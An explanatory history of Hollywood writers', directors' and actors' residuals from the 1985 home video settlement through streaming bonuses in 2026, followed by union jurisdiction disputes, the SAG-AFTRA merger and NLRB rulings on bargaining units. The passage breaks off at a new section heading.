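The directors settled first. In July 1984 the dispute nearly caused the first strike in their guild's 50-year history, but they accepted 1.5 and 1.8 percent of the producer's gross. Pattern bargaining then worked against the writers, who wanted 1.2 percent of the distributor's gross and had taken their claim to arbitration. The two sides chose an arbitrator in January 1985, and he was due to take up the case on March 4, four days after the writers' contract expired.

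The writers never got a ruling. A guild negotiator complained that the AMPTP submitted its final offer five minutes after the contract expired at midnight on a Thursday, and Nicholas Counter, the AMPTP's president, complained that the guild rejected it within three or four minutes. When the guild's Los Angeles members met that Friday night, nearly 72 percent of those voting rejected the offer, but only 61 percent voted to strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Movie and TV Writers Vote Industry Strike*. A group calling itself the Union Blues campaigned openly for the contract. Its spokesman, the screenwriter Lionel Chetwynd, said that no one in the group was thrilled with the offer, but that they were weighing it against a long strike.

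Naomi Gurian, the guild's executive director, ranked the cassette issue about fourth among the writers' concerns, behind health benefits, more creative rights for television writers and a larger share of profits for screenwriters, but she thought it was the studios' top concern. The guild soon traded the issue away, as a union in that position is likely to do.

Within days a federal mediator brought the two sides together for a 16-hour session. According to sources quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Striking Film, TV Writers Vote on New 3-Year Contract*, the guild accepted the directors' formula and dropped the arbitration, which covered cassette sales from 1983 to early 1985. In return, the AMPTP's concessions included $1 million for a health plan for freelance television writers. The guild's leaders recommended the deal. The newspaper described the walkout as six days old when members voted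 on the deal, while the guild's history puts it at two weeks, perhaps because members were supposed to stop writing as soon as the old contract expired. The strikers had not yet put up a picket line.

A guild member later recalled in News From ME's *Today's Video Link* that the guild had "splintered and folded" in 1985. The description is harsh but hard to dispute. Almost two-fifths of voters had opposed a strike from the first day, and the directors were already working under the studios' formula, so the leaders had little reason to expect the studios to give way. Dropping the arbitration may have been the more damaging mistake, because arbitration was the only chance to have a neutral person decide what the clause from the 1970s meant, though nobody can say whether the writers would have won.

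In 1986 the actors also gave up their demand for a share of the distributor's gross. They had wanted 3.6 percent, and 87 percent of the members who returned ballots had authorized a strike. They settled without one for 4.5 percent of the first $1 million of the producer's gross, 5.4 percent after that, and a lump sum of $3 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Actors and Producers Reach Tentative Pact* (1986). Union leaders remembered their members' losses in the 1980 strike. Frank Maxwell, president of the broadcast performers' union, compared the result to beating the Chicago Bears 3–0. The producers had also wanted to end residuals on pay-per-view showings in the first year after a film's theatrical release, but the actors kept them.

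Together, the three guilds had asked for about $3.00 of the $50 wholesale price and got 75 cents. The same newspaper report put domestic cassette sales in 1985 at $1.5 billion. If all of that had been wholesale revenue from films under guild contracts, which it surely was not, the writers alone would have lost about $13.5 million a year by accepting 0.3 percent instead of 1.2 percent. Even a small fraction of that would soon have exceeded the $1 million that went to their health plan.

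### Were cassettes costly and untested?

The studios argued that home video was an expensive business with an uncertain future. That was a fair description in 1980, when about 2 percent of American homes had a videocassette recorder and a recorded film cost between $50 and $90. The studios also regarded the machines as a threat. Jack Valenti, their chief lobbyist, called them "millions of little tapeworms." Universal and Disney sued Sony in the 1970s, arguing that home recorders helped people infringe copyright, and the case lasted until the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Sony in January 1984.

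Yet the studios were already investing in home video. *The Brave New Ancillary World*, a chapter on the film industry in the 1980s, notes that the major studios put 477 titles on video between January 1979 and March 1980. Only 50 had been available before. Home video supplied 7 percent of the industry's film revenue in 1980 ($280 million) and nearly 39 percent in 1990 ($5.1 billion). It earned more than American movie theaters. By 1989 almost 70 percent of homes with a television had a video recorder.

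The market had already been tested when the guilds conceded. According to Waterman, analysts put sales and rentals of recorded tapes and discs at more than $1 billion in 1983, a year before the directors settled. Uncertainty could justify a low rate at first, or a threshold like the one the actors accepted in 1980, but it could not justify keeping the low base once the market had grown. A clause that raised the base as total sales grew would have dealt with the risk, but the settlement's only provision of this kind was the small step from 1.5 to 1.8 percent.

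The studios had a better argument about rentals. Once a studio had sold a tape, American copyright law allowed the buyer to rent it out without paying the studio again. On a tape with a list price of $99.95, the studio received about $63, while a video store that rented it 45 times at $3 would take in $135. In 1988 rentals made up more than 80 percent of the stores' business, so much of what the public spent on tapes never reached the studios. But the guilds were asking for a share only of what the studios collected, and the writers' 1.2 percent of $63 would have come to 76 cents.

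Studios then found that they could sell tapes directly to the public at lower prices. Paramount cut *Star Trek II* from $79.95 to $39.95 in 1982 and sold more than 100,000 copies. In one week in 1987, it sold 2.5 million copies of *Top Gun* at $26.95, for more than $40 million wholesale. If the 1985 terms applied to that film, the producer's gross was $8 million, and the writers' share was $15,000 on the first million and $126,000 on the rest, a total of $141,000. The formula the guild had wanted would have given them $480,000.

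The 80 percent allowance for costs also looks generous, though it had to cover marketing and distribution as well as manufacturing. The clearest figures come from the DVD years. HuffPost's *Reflections on Residuals* calculated an average price of $12.45 per disc in 2006 and estimated that each disc cost 25 to 35 cents to manufacture and package. If $12.45 was the wholesale price, the formula set aside almost $10 of it for costs. The 20 percent figure began as the price independent companies paid for films when the business was new and risky. The studios kept it after the risk had gone, and an outside distributor bidding for *Top Gun* in 1987 would surely have had to offer more.

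### The 1988 strike and joint audits

Resentment over the 1985 settlement helped bring about the longest strike in the Writers Guild's history. Carl Gottlieb, who later served on its negotiating committee, recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Then -- and now* that guild officers spent two years meeting privately with members to explain the "unpleasant formula" they had been forced to accept. When talks failed in 1988, members voted overwhelmingly to strike and stayed out for 22 weeks. The networks aired reruns until production fully resumed in December and turned to unscripted shows, which needed no guild writers.

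By then, the writers and the studios were also fighting over several other markets. Studios said that residuals made one-hour dramas too expensive to sell to local stations, and the actors had already agreed to changes on that basis in 1986. The writers accepted a sliding scale. They would receive the usual residual on a drama that sold for $650,000 an episode, as little as half of it on a cheaper one, and up to one and a half times as much on a more expensive one. In exchange, the guild won an increase to 2 percent in the residual for broadcast shows on basic cable, its first residuals for programs made for basic cable, and better creative rights. The home video formula did not change. Both sides claimed to be content with the deal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood May Take the Drama Out of Settling Disputes*.

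The writers, directors and actors also persuaded the AMPTP to pay for a joint program to audit residuals. When residuals are a percentage of receipts, they depend on figures the company reports, which a single writer has no practical way to check. The writers' 2020 contract, which still provides for the joint audits, requires companies to send the guild quarterly reports that separate cassette revenue from pay television. The guild may also inspect the companies' books, and late payments bear interest at 1.5 percent a month. Auditors are especially useful when a studio sells many films in one package, because it could assign too little of the price to a film with high residuals. The contract requires a "fair and reasonable" division, and the guild can take an unfair one to arbitration.

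An auditor can check only whether a studio followed the agreed formula, and a studio that paid 1.5 percent on a fifth of its wholesale receipts had complied.

### The DVD years

When DVDs replaced cassettes in the late 1990s, the guilds' contracts already covered them. The directors' contract defines a cassette to include any similar device "now known or hereafter devised," including discs, and the writers' definition is nearly as broad. Broad definitions normally favor a union because they bring a new product under the contract at once. But these definitions also applied the existing cassette residual rate to DVDs, so the guilds had no uncovered product for which to negotiate new terms.

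DVDs sold so well that the payments grew anyway. Directors' home video residuals rose from $29 million in 2000 to $53 million in 2003, according to the Directors Guild of America. The guild's president, the director Michael Apted, cited that growth when he explained why the guild would not try to change the formula in 2004. He called it "the wrong issue at the wrong time." He also said that directors were paid whether or not their films made a profit.

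The writers disagreed. Cheryl Rhoden, an official of the western branch of their guild, told TVWeek that for every $300 of DVD sales the studio made $200 in profit and the writer received $1, which is about what the formula yields. An industry insider replied that profitable discs had to offset unprofitable movies. Counter argued in Screen Daily that studios should pay no home video residuals at all, because 99 percent of films had not recovered their costs by the time they came out on disc. The studios had lost the same argument over profit in 1960. Neither side persuaded the other, and the writers failed again when they tried to raise the rate in 2007.

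Some studios have also applied the 80 percent deduction to people whose individual contracts give them a share of a show's profits. Disney did this with older shows it supplied to streaming services by classifying the revenue as home video, according to RightsTech's *Disney Keeps 80% of Streaming Revenue By Calling It ‘Home Video’* (2021). This left only 20 percent for the stars and others to share.

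Home video sales had been large enough to make residuals of a fraction of a percent worthwhile for guild members, but those sales were disappearing. The directors' home video residuals on feature films fell from $40 million in 2009 to $14 million in 2018, although their residuals from all sources rose from $261 million to $416 million over roughly the same period.

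## The internet and streaming, 2001–2026

The guilds had a residual for internet viewing well before home video collapsed. In 2001 the writers won 1.2 percent of the license fee when a company rented films or television programs to viewers online, according to the Writers Guild of America East. The rate also covered subscription video on demand (SVOD), the kind of service that Netflix now sells. Writers still earn that rate on films. If a studio licenses a film to Netflix for $1 million over five years, the credited writers receive $600 from each $50,000 installment, according to WGA's *Residuals Survival Guide*, or $12,000 over the whole license.

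The writers' 2001 contract did not cover purchased downloads, free viewing with advertisements, or programs made for the internet. The writers struck over all three in 2007.

### The demands of 2007

In 2006 Apple announced that it would sell films for download through its iTunes store. Some companies were already asking established writers to write short episodes for mobile phones without pay, according to the WGA's *How the Web Was Won* (2023). The guild wanted its contract to cover original internet programs. It also wanted residuals when companies reused films and television shows online, and access to the companies' internet deals.

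Members had resented the DVD residual since 1985, and the guild wanted to raise that too. John August, a screenwriter who blogged during the strike, expected downloads to replace DVDs and thought the guild had to set a fair download rate right away. The studios wanted to pay for downloads at the DVD rate, so the two demands were hard to separate. Nicholas Counter, the AMPTP's president, said the companies could not move on any other issue while the guild sought to change the DVD formula. The guild dropped its DVD demand on November 4, hours before the strike was due to start, but the two sides remained far apart on internet issues.

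The concession cost writers less than they probably feared. By Sanson's figures, DVD sales have fallen more than 86 percent since 2008, so a higher rate would have paid well for only a few years.

More than 12,000 writers went on strike on November 5. Television suffered first because writers had finished only about half of the season's scripts. Talks broke off in early December, and the strike lasted 100 days.

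Estimates of what the 2007–08 writers' strike cost the Los Angeles economy ranged from about $380 million, by UCLA's Anderson School of Management, to about $2.1 billion, by Jack Kyser, an economist at the county's development corporation. Such estimates depend heavily on whether economists count only permanently lost wages and production spending or also the sales that restaurants, shops and suppliers lose. Economists must also decide whether to count postponed productions as losses.

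### The directors settle first again

The directors reached their own agreement on January 17, 2008, while the writers were still on strike. The DGA (2008) announced that it had won jurisdiction over internet programs, residuals for ad-supported viewing, and roughly twice the existing rate for paid downloads. The download rate applied to the distributor's gross. *First glance at deal summary* (2008), a post on the pro-strike blog United Hollywood, said the studios had called that base a non-starter when the writers asked for it. The blogger complained that the DVD formula had not improved and asked how the guild would check the distributor's figures.

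The writers reached a tentative deal three weeks later. It was much the same as the directors' deal, a source told Digital Media Law (2008), except on cable television and on ad-supported viewing, where the writers would receive a percentage in the third year. The extra weeks on strike therefore gained the writers little. But the strike probably helped the directors get their terms, since the studios had offered the writers far less in November. The directors' settlement, which had tied the writers to a poor formula in 1985, this time gave them most of what they wanted on the internet.

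| Use | Studios' offer, November 4, 2007 | Contract, February 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| New prime-time network show, free with ads | Nothing for six weeks, then 0.24% of distributor's gross | Nothing for 17 or 24 days, then a small fixed sum; 2% of distributor's gross from the contract's third year |
| Older television show, free with ads | 0.24% | 2% |
| Film, free with ads | Nothing | 1.2% |
| Download to keep | 0.3–0.36% | 0.36%, then 0.65% (films) or 0.7% (television) |
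| Download to rent | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Original internet programs | Not covered | Covered, with a narrow exception |

The guild's presidents summed up the deal for members as "When they get paid, we get paid," in United Hollywood's *Letter From The Presidents With Deal Summary* (2008). More than 92 percent of voters chose to end the strike, according to the guild's magazine, *Written By*. World Screen's *WGA Members Agree to Ratify New Contract* reported that 93.6 percent of 4,060 voters later approved the contract.

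### What the 2008 contract paid

The guild's comparison lists only the higher download rates. The full terms, printed in Next TV's *Tentative WGA Pact Sets New-Media Residuals*, apply a lower rate to the first 50,000 copies of a film and the first 100,000 of a television program.

If a film sells 200,000 downloads and the distributor receives $10 for each, the writers get $1,800 on the first 50,000 and $9,750 on the rest, a total of $11,550. The DVD formula would have paid them $6,000, and 1.2 percent of the distributor's gross would have paid $24,000. The guild's residuals guide still gives the two film rates as 20 percent of 1.8 percent and 20 percent of 3.25 percent, so the download formula keeps the one-fifth base from the cassette years.

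The payments for free viewing were small. In the contract's first two years, a studio owed 3 percent of the usual residual base for each 26 weeks it kept a network show online, which came to $654 for a one-hour program in the first year. A prime-time repeat on a major network paid the full base, so a writer lost about 97 percent of the payment if the network put an episode online instead of repeating it. In the third year, the 2 percent formula replaced the fixed sum. Networks often showed programs on their own websites, with no outside buyer to set a price, so the contract valued 26 weeks of a one-hour program at $40,000, which gave the writer $800.

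Coverage was the more valuable gain. The contract covered an internet program if its writer was a professional, meaning someone with one film or television credit, 13 weeks of employment in film, television or radio, a professionally produced play, or a published novel. It also covered any program that drew on an existing guild-covered show. It covered original work by newcomers only if the production cost more than $15,000 a minute, $300,000 a program, or $500,000 for a series order. If spending later passed one of these thresholds, coverage applied retroactively.

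WGA East's *Sideletter on Literary Material Written for Programs Made for New Media* (2008) limited the contract's coverage to platforms known on February 13, 2008. This wording was narrower than the cassette clause that had been applied to DVDs, so it gave the guild less automatic protection but left it free to seek a better rate for the next invention.

Coverage gave writers of original internet programs pension and health contributions, credit protection and access to arbitration, but no guaranteed minimum fee, so they had to negotiate their own pay. This mattered little for two-minute web videos but a great deal once Netflix began to commission dramas that cost as much as television dramas.

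### High-budget streaming series

In 2014 the writers won minimum pay for programs made for subscription streaming services above a set budget (high-budget SVOD). That year the directors negotiated a new residual for these programs, as Bedrossian describes, and the other guilds adopted it. The residual followed the pay-television model and depended on the number of subscribers. The directors tripled it in 2017, and the other guilds again followed. The writers also won their first residual for foreign streaming that year.

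A percentage of the license fee works poorly when a service makes a program for itself, because there may be no independent sale. The subscriber formula avoids this problem by starting from a fixed amount. In SAG-AFTRA's example of a guest star on a half-hour show under the 2023 rates, that amount is $3,206. The contract multiplies it by 150 percent because the service has many American subscribers, and by 45 percent for the first year, which gives $2,164.05. Replacing the 150 percent with a foreign factor of 90 percent gives another $1,298.43, for a worldwide total of $3,462.48.

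The formula does not depend on how many people watch the show. An actor in a worldwide hit received the same residual as an actor in a failure on the same service if both had earned the same fee.

### Why writers and actors still fell behind

A streaming service that keeps a show for itself gives up most of the later sales that used to earn writers and actors residuals. Sanson argues that even a very popular show has no resale value when the service holds it exclusively and permanently.

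Seasons also became shorter, and streaming services accelerated the trend. The number of episodes fell by 30 percent on broadcast television and 49 percent on cable, though the number of series rose. Writer-producers usually earn a fee for each episode, so a short season spread over many months lowers their weekly pay. Their median weekly pay fell by 23 percent in the decade to 2023, according to guild figures that Sanson cites, and the share working for the minimum rose from 2 percent to almost a quarter. The guild had responded in 2017 with limits on how long a company could keep a writer on a short season without paying more.

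Streaming services also kept viewing figures secret. Hollywood had relied on outside firms such as Nielsen to measure television audiences, but streaming services usually published only subscriber totals or lists of their ten most popular titles. Writers and actors therefore could not prove that a show was a hit when they negotiated their next fee. Aaron Paul, a star of the cable series *Breaking Bad*, said he had earned nothing from Netflix streaming the show, according to Fortune (2023).

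Average salaries were less bleak than such accounts suggest. After inflation, the average television writer's salary rose from $177,000 in 1995 to $229,000 in 2021, while the average film writer's fell from $324,000 to $205,000. These figures exclude producing fees, where much of the loss occurred, and members who found no work. Film writers also suffered because studios released fewer films and preferred existing properties to original scripts.

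Total residual payments to the WGA's members also rose, from $333 million in 2011 to $493.6 million in 2021, and streaming supplied 45 percent of the 2021 total. Over the last six years of that period, growth in streaming residuals more than made up for a 71 percent fall in those from home video and a 41 percent fall in those from basic cable. Sanson points out that the total could have grown simply because there were more titles, with each writer earning no more. The evidence therefore supports the complaint that many writers had shorter jobs, lower weekly pay and less to live on between shows, but not the broader complaint that pay fell generally.

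### A bonus for successful shows

In 2023 the writers struck for nearly five months and the actors for nearly four. The contracts that followed tied some streaming pay to viewing for the first time. A high-budget program earns a bonus if its views in the first 90 days equal at least 20 percent of the service's domestic subscribers. The number of views is the total time people spent watching divided by the program's running time.

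On a service with 80 million domestic subscribers, for example, a program would need 16 million views to earn the bonus. A two-hour film would reach that threshold with 32 million hours of viewing, but an eight-hour season would need 128 million. Someone who stops halfway through a season counts as half a view, so a long series has to keep people watching to qualify. Smaller services require fewer views, and The Ankler's *The First Shows Where Writers Scored Streaming Bonuses* suggested that writers might find it easier to earn the bonus from Peacock or Paramount+ than from larger rivals.

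For writers, the bonus was 50 percent of the fixed residual, or $9,031 for a half-hour episode, $16,415 for a one-hour episode and $40,500 for a film on the largest services. The actors' bonus was 100 percent, but the cast received three quarters of it. The rest went to a fund for other performers, which the union and the AMPTP run jointly. In SAG-AFTRA's example, the guest star would receive an extra $2,596.86.

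In 2026 the writers raised their bonus to 75 percent for projects released after January 1, 2027, according to the WGA (2026). That should bring the bonus for a one-hour Netflix episode to about $25,000. The fixed residual rose more slowly. The guild calculates that three years of fixed residuals for such an episode came to $87,546 under the old terms, and will come to $89,370 at the new contract's first-year rates and $93,895 at its fourth-year rates. Amazon and Disney pay the same amounts. Under the old terms, a one-hour episode paid $53,622 on Apple's service and $36,478 on HBO Max or Peacock.

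The increase for Netflix is about 7 percent over the four years, while most minimum fees rise by about 11 percent. The fixed residual is still substantial, since at the 2022 rate $87,546 was worth about as much as the residuals from three and a half prime-time repeats on a major network. But a writer credited on one episode of an eight-part season collects it once, while a writer on a 22-episode network series might have been credited on two or three.

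In 2026 the companies also sought to cut writers' pay for episodes licensed to foreign free television by ending the fixed payment and leaving only 1.2 percent of the revenue. The guild agreed to a compromise for dramas made for high-budget streaming, under which the fixed payment rises or falls with the sale price. A half-hour program must sell for about $282,000 for the writer to receive the full payment, and a sale at half that price earns the writer half the payment. Streaming companies may sell more of their shows to broadcasters, in which case writers will bear part of the risk of a low price.

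### What the bonus has paid

SAG-AFTRA expected its streaming bonus to be worth about $40 million a year, or $120 million over the contract. Fortune reported that Fran Drescher, then the union's president, described the likely beneficiaries as "a thimble worth of shows." The first payments arrived in late 2024. SAG-AFTRA warned in *First HBSVOD Bonus Payments* (2024) that performers who had been paid residuals in advance under their contracts might not receive a check.

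The Ankler reported that at least five series, including *Bridgerton*, qualified for the writers' bonus in the first half of 2024. The South Korean series *Squid Game* was ineligible because it was not made under the guild's contract. Hunter Ries, a longtime assistant, earned the bonus with his first writing credit, an episode of *Avatar: The Last Airbender*, according to *What We Gained* in Written By. The episode came out weeks after the bonus took effect.

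On Netflix, films have qualified for the streaming bonus more easily than series. *What Netflix Shows and Movies Were Eligible for the WGA Streaming Bonus*, an analysis by the fan site What's on Netflix, estimated that about 20 of the service's 2024 films, just under half, reached the threshold. Across all streaming, only about 4 percent of output qualified, according to The A.V. Club's *Only 4% of streaming output qualifies as a hit*, and fewer than 30 Netflix titles did in 2025. If 30 had qualified, all of them dramas with eight one-hour episodes, the writers would have earned about $3.9 million in bonuses, less than 1 percent of the residuals the guild's members received that year.

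The actors' shared fund has also been small. The Denver Gazette (2025) described its creation in September 2025. In October 2026 the union was preparing to distribute about $1.5 million to some 700 performers, about 0.4 percent of its members, for work on 2024 titles, according to a Deadline story summarized in the Russian trade report *Менее 1% членов SAG-AFTRA получат бонусы за успехи стриминговых проектов* (Фильм Про, 2026). The average payment would be a little over $2,100. If the $1.5 million is the full 25 percent share for that year, the whole bonus was worth about $6 million, compared with the $40 million the union had forecast.

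The threshold explains much of the shortfall. A bonus paid only for hits cannot replace repeats and local sales, which also paid people who worked on moderately successful shows.

### Can residuals survive streaming?

Sanson thinks the guilds are trying to repair a system that no longer fits the business. Residuals give workers a share of the proceeds as a company sells a title in one market after another. Streaming subscribers pay for access to a whole library, so it is hard to determine how much revenue a particular show produced. He argues that a show's popularity is only loosely related to its financial value, so a bonus based on views may bring workers little. He would prefer a smaller industry that employs fewer people for longer periods at steady wages.

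The guilds have heard similar arguments before. According to the WGA's history of the 2007 strike, the studios predicted losses from cable and home video and used those predictions to pay writers less. Sean Astin, who now leads SAG-AFTRA, also thinks bargaining can adapt. In SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), he called the 2026 contract "a structural agreement" that deals with the realities of streaming. More than 91 percent of voting members approved the contract.

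In *The Future of Work in Hollywood*, which draws on their book *Boom to Bust: How Streaming Broke Hollywood Workers*, Banks and Fortmueller (2026) connect workers' troubles to streaming but also describe problems in the bargaining itself. Members of the same union often want different things, and leaders cannot easily add demands once talks have started. Leonard Chassman, who ran the Screen Actors Guild's staff from 1984 to 2000, told them that the two sides' negotiators had become "maybe too friendly for the good of the union." He left before streaming began, so his account bears more on the home video years, but it is a reason to doubt that technology made every weak formula inevitable.

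Recent figures partly support Sanson's argument. The writers' streaming residuals fell for the first time in 2025, from $346.6 million to $330.7 million, according to a Variety story summarized in Фильм Про's *Конец потокового Клондайка* (2026). Total residuals were $535.5 million, 18 percent below their 2022 peak after inflation. Income from older films and shows licensed to streaming services had been making up for falling television and DVD income, and it is now shrinking too. But residuals on programs made for streaming continued to grow. Their formula does not require a resale, so the guilds have already partly adapted the old system.

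That formula still depends on new shows, so a service that orders fewer programs will owe fewer residuals in later years, however good the rate. Members who lose work may also lose their health insurance, since a SAG-AFTRA member must earn at least $28,933 a year under union contracts to qualify. In 2023 the writers came closer to what Sanson proposes when they won minimum staff sizes and guaranteed periods of employment, but those rules take effect only when a company decides to make a series. Astin told members in October 2026 that "no agreement can make studios produce more or make audiences watch" (Fuster, 2026, *Sean Astin Responds to SAG Actors' Outcry Over Health Insurance*).

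## How new media changed which union represents whom

A new medium often changes which union bargains for a worker, or whether any union does, before anyone negotiates over pay. Television divided performers between two unions with separate contracts and benefits, so for decades no health plan counted everything a performer earned under both unions' contracts. SAG-AFTRA's plan now counts all of a performer's earnings under the union's contracts.

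### Film actors and live performers

In the late 1940s the Screen Actors Guild (SAG) represented film actors, and the American Federation of Radio Artists (AFRA) represented radio performers. Television used both kinds of performers, along with stage actors and variety acts. According to NYU Libraries, which hold the radio union's archive, disputes over these performers led the unions' parent body to create a joint organization, the Television Authority, in April 1950. The parent body gave the new organization jurisdiction over all television work.

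The Authority soon won a contract that made producers pay for rehearsals. One dancer told Time that rehearsals had become much better organized as a result. The magazine also noted that producers could now save money only by hiring fewer people, especially dancers and choruses.

SAG refused to join the Authority. At NLRB hearings in Los Angeles in 1950, it argued that "motion picture actors are motion picture actors" whether their films went to theaters or to television. The Authority defined the work by where audiences saw it rather than by how producers made it, as SAG did. SAG won the final NLRB election on the question in 1952, according to SAG-AFTRA. That year it signed its first contracts for filmed television, which included payments for a small number of reruns. Writers won rerun payments a year later. SAG also allowed the talent agency MCA to produce filmed television, to create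 work for SAG members.

In September 1952 the parent body confirmed SAG's jurisdiction over everything shot on film. The Television Authority merged with AFRA, which became the American Federation of Television and Radio Artists (AFTRA) and represented performers in live television. An actor could now play similar parts for the same network under two different unions, depending on whether the show was shot on film or broadcast live.

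### The writers merge in 1954

Writers were divided in much the same way, among guilds for film, radio and television. As late as 1951, television writers had no overall contract with producers, according to Television Obscurities. Some producers released films written for television in theaters, and others showed films written for theaters on television, without paying the writers again. The Screen Writers Guild confronted the producer Hal Roach Jr. over one such release in January 1952.

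Union representation of newswriters also varied by network. At ABC and CBS, one guild represented both radio and television newswriters. NBC had a similar arrangement until 1951, but by early 1954 its television newswriters were under a contract with a different pair of guilds, according to the National Labor Relations Board's *American Broadcasting Co*. Those guilds argued that their contract should stop the NLRB from reconsidering who represented the writers, but the NLRB rejected the argument.

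The film, radio and television groups merged in 1954 to form the eastern and western branches of the Writers Guild of America, which bargain together. They kept separate screen and television agreements until 1970, when the guild combined them in a single Minimum Basic Agreement, according to the Writers Guild of America East. The directors merged their film and broadcasting guilds in 1960.

The writers probably found it easier to merge because they did it before they had pension or health plans to combine. AFTRA's health and pension benefits began in 1956 and 1958, and SAG's plan followed from the 1960 strike. After that, any merger of the performers' unions raised the question of what would happen to the two sets of benefits.

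### Videotape and split earnings

Videotape, which networks began using in 1956, made the 1952 division hard to apply. Producers made taped shows with television cameras in a studio, like live broadcasts, but could edit them and sell reruns, as with film. By 1958 SAG and AFTRA had taken a dispute over taped commercials to the NLRB. In general AFTRA covered soap operas, game shows and other programs that descended from live television, and SAG covered whatever producers shot on film. For some taped programs, producers could choose between the unions.

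The unions limited that choice by bargaining together. They first negotiated the contract for prime-time network drama jointly in 1974, and in 1981 they agreed to negotiate, ratify and administer several contracts together. But they kept separate benefit plans, each with its own earnings requirement. If both plans had required $28,933 a year, the present threshold for health insurance, a performer who earned $20,000 under SAG contracts and $15,000 under AFTRA contracts would have qualified for neither, even though the $35,000 total exceeded the threshold and employers had contributed to both plans.

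Supporters of a merger centered their campaign on this problem. Their leaflet *Merger Protects Your Health & Retirement / Pension & Health Benefits* claimed that thousands of members failed to qualify for benefits because their work was split between unions. It also blamed the division for higher premiums and lower pension accruals since 2003. The first claim follows from how the plans worked, though the leaflet gave no exact figure. The second is weaker, since health insurance became more expensive for nearly everyone in those years.

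### Why the merger took until 2012

The unions had considered merging since 1937, and AFTRA's archive holds studies, committee papers and ballots from repeated attempts. Both constitutions required approval from 60 percent of the members voting, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Merger Agreement*, so a large minority in either union could block a merger. In 2003 a merger failed in SAG even though nearly 58 percent of those voting were in favor, according to a history of the union by Film Connection, a film school. Opponents argued that actors should not share a union with news anchors and disc jockeys.

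Digital cameras then made the division more damaging to SAG. In 2008 the two unions fell out and bargained separately with the studios. AFTRA settled, but SAG's contract expired on July 1 and its talks broke down in November despite a federal mediator. The dispute badly split the guild, according to a timeline from ABC 17 News. Moderates had the chief negotiator dismissed in January 2009, and in April the leadership accepted a two-year contract by only 53 to 47 percent. Meanwhile the studios were shooting most of their new prime-time pilots digitally, under AFTRA contracts. SAG had won jurisdiction over filmed television in 1952, but that mattered much less once producers could make a drama without film.

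In March 2012 the members approved a merger by 82 percent in SAG and 86 percent in AFTRA, according to SAG-AFTRA. The new union had more than 150,000 members. SAG's members had seen how a separate AFTRA contract could hurt them when studios could choose between the two unions' contracts. That threat does not fully explain the size of the vote, since the problem of split benefits was much older.

The merger did not combine the benefit plans, which are legally separate from the union. Employers and unions jointly appoint the plans' trustees, an arrangement that dates to the Taft-Hartley Act's limits on union-controlled funds. In 2012 the new union's national board could only pass a resolution encouraging the trustees to merge the plans (Rodgers, 2012, *National Board Report*). The health plans combined about five years later.

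The SAG and AFTRA pension plans remained separate. Pension plans owe money decades into the future, so the trustees have to ensure that one group's contributions do not pay for promises to the other. In the 2026 contract, the studios agreed to contribute an additional 1 percent toward a single plan, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* (2026). The unions and studios expect to complete the merger by January 1, 2028, more than 75 years after the performers' unions divided television between them.

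### Two unions claim the lights

Television also set technicians against stagehands. CBS had a contract with each group's union, and neither contract made clear who should light television shows. The worst disputes were over broadcasts away from the studio. Each union asked CBS to give the work to its members. CBS refused both and divided the work by improvised rules, and each union staged stoppages when an assignment went to the other. NBC and ABC had the same problem.

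When CBS assigned stagehands the lighting for a major broadcast from the Waldorf-Astoria Hotel in New York, the technicians refused to operate the cameras, and CBS had to cancel the program. The company filed a charge under a section of the Taft-Hartley Act that forbids a union from striking to take work from another group of employees. The NLRB found that the technicians had no right to the work under their contract or any NLRB order. It told them to stop striking for it but declined to say who should do the lighting.

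The case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Nat'l Labor Relations Bd. v. Radio & Television Broadcast Engineers Union* (1961). Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the NLRB had to decide which of the two groups should get the work. He reasoned that looking only at contracts and earlier orders would leave most such disputes unsettled, because those documents rarely covered the work in question. The NLRB objected that Congress had given it no standards for choosing. Black replied that it could rely on "experience and common sense" and the standards arbitrators used, such as the employer's past practice and industry custom.

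The ruling gave unions a way to settle such disputes without shutting down a broadcast, but it left much of the decision to the NLRB. The board's criteria also suit established work better than new work, because a new technology has no settled custom. Each union can plausibly describe the new job as a version of its old one, as SAG and the Television Authority both did in 1950.

### Can an employer redefine the unit?

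Newspapers faced a related question when computers replaced typesetting machines. In Nashville, the typographers' contract for 1972 to 1975 gave their union "all composing room work" and listed the machines by name. The newspapers' printing company then began using scanners that could read a reporter's typed copy, so nobody in the composing room had to type it again. After more than two years of talks, the company insisted on a new clause removing scanners, computer terminals and general-purpose computers from the union's work. It put the clause into effect in early 1978, after negotiations deadlocked.

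When bargaining deadlocks, an employer may decide on its own which employees do a task, but not who belongs to the bargaining unit. The law treats the first as a mandatory subject of bargaining and the second as a permissive one. The Nashville contract defined both in one clause, so any change to the tasks seemed to change the unit. The NLRB ruled against the company, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision. In *Newspaper Printing Corporation v. National Labor Relations Board*, Engel (1982) wrote for the court that such a clause "covers people" and cannot reserve particular functions for them forever, though everyone the union had represented would still have a union.

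In another case, a similar company had lost because its clause covered only employees doing whatever work the company might assign to the composing room. That wording would have let it remove people from the unit whenever it liked.

In 1993 the National Labor Relations Board adopted a general test in a case involving the *Antelope Valley Press*, a California newspaper whose contract also defined the bargaining unit by its work. After bargaining to deadlock over a proposal to give some of that work to people outside the unit, the newspaper had put the proposal into effect. Under the test, as restated in the Board's *McDonnell Douglas Corp* (1994), an employer may transfer the work to other employees after a deadlock, but it may not change the description of the unit or insist that the people who receive the work stay outside it.

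The aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas failed to qualify under that rule. It had transferred computing staff on paper from one of its companies to another, without changing their jobs or workplace, and treated them as no longer in the unit. This removed the people from the unit rather than the work, and the NLRB held that the company could not do so without the union's consent.

The test protects union membership better than jobs. In *Local 666 v. Nat'l Labor Relations Bd* (1990), a Cleveland television station ended its news camera operators' exclusive right to shoot news and let camera operators from another union do some of it. The union said it had lost at least 10 percent of its work, with no limit on further losses. A federal appeals court allowed the change because the union still represented the same people. The judges conceded that an employer could use a clause allowing this to pit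 unions against each other by always choosing the cheaper one. They suggested that unions write separate clauses for the unit and for its work, or ask the NLRB to certify a unit defined by its work.

Courts have not always agreed with the NLRB about what counts as changing a unit's scope. Randolph (2016), writing for the same appeals court, rejected the Board's finding that a company had done so by moving work from one unit to another.

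### Work outside the contracts

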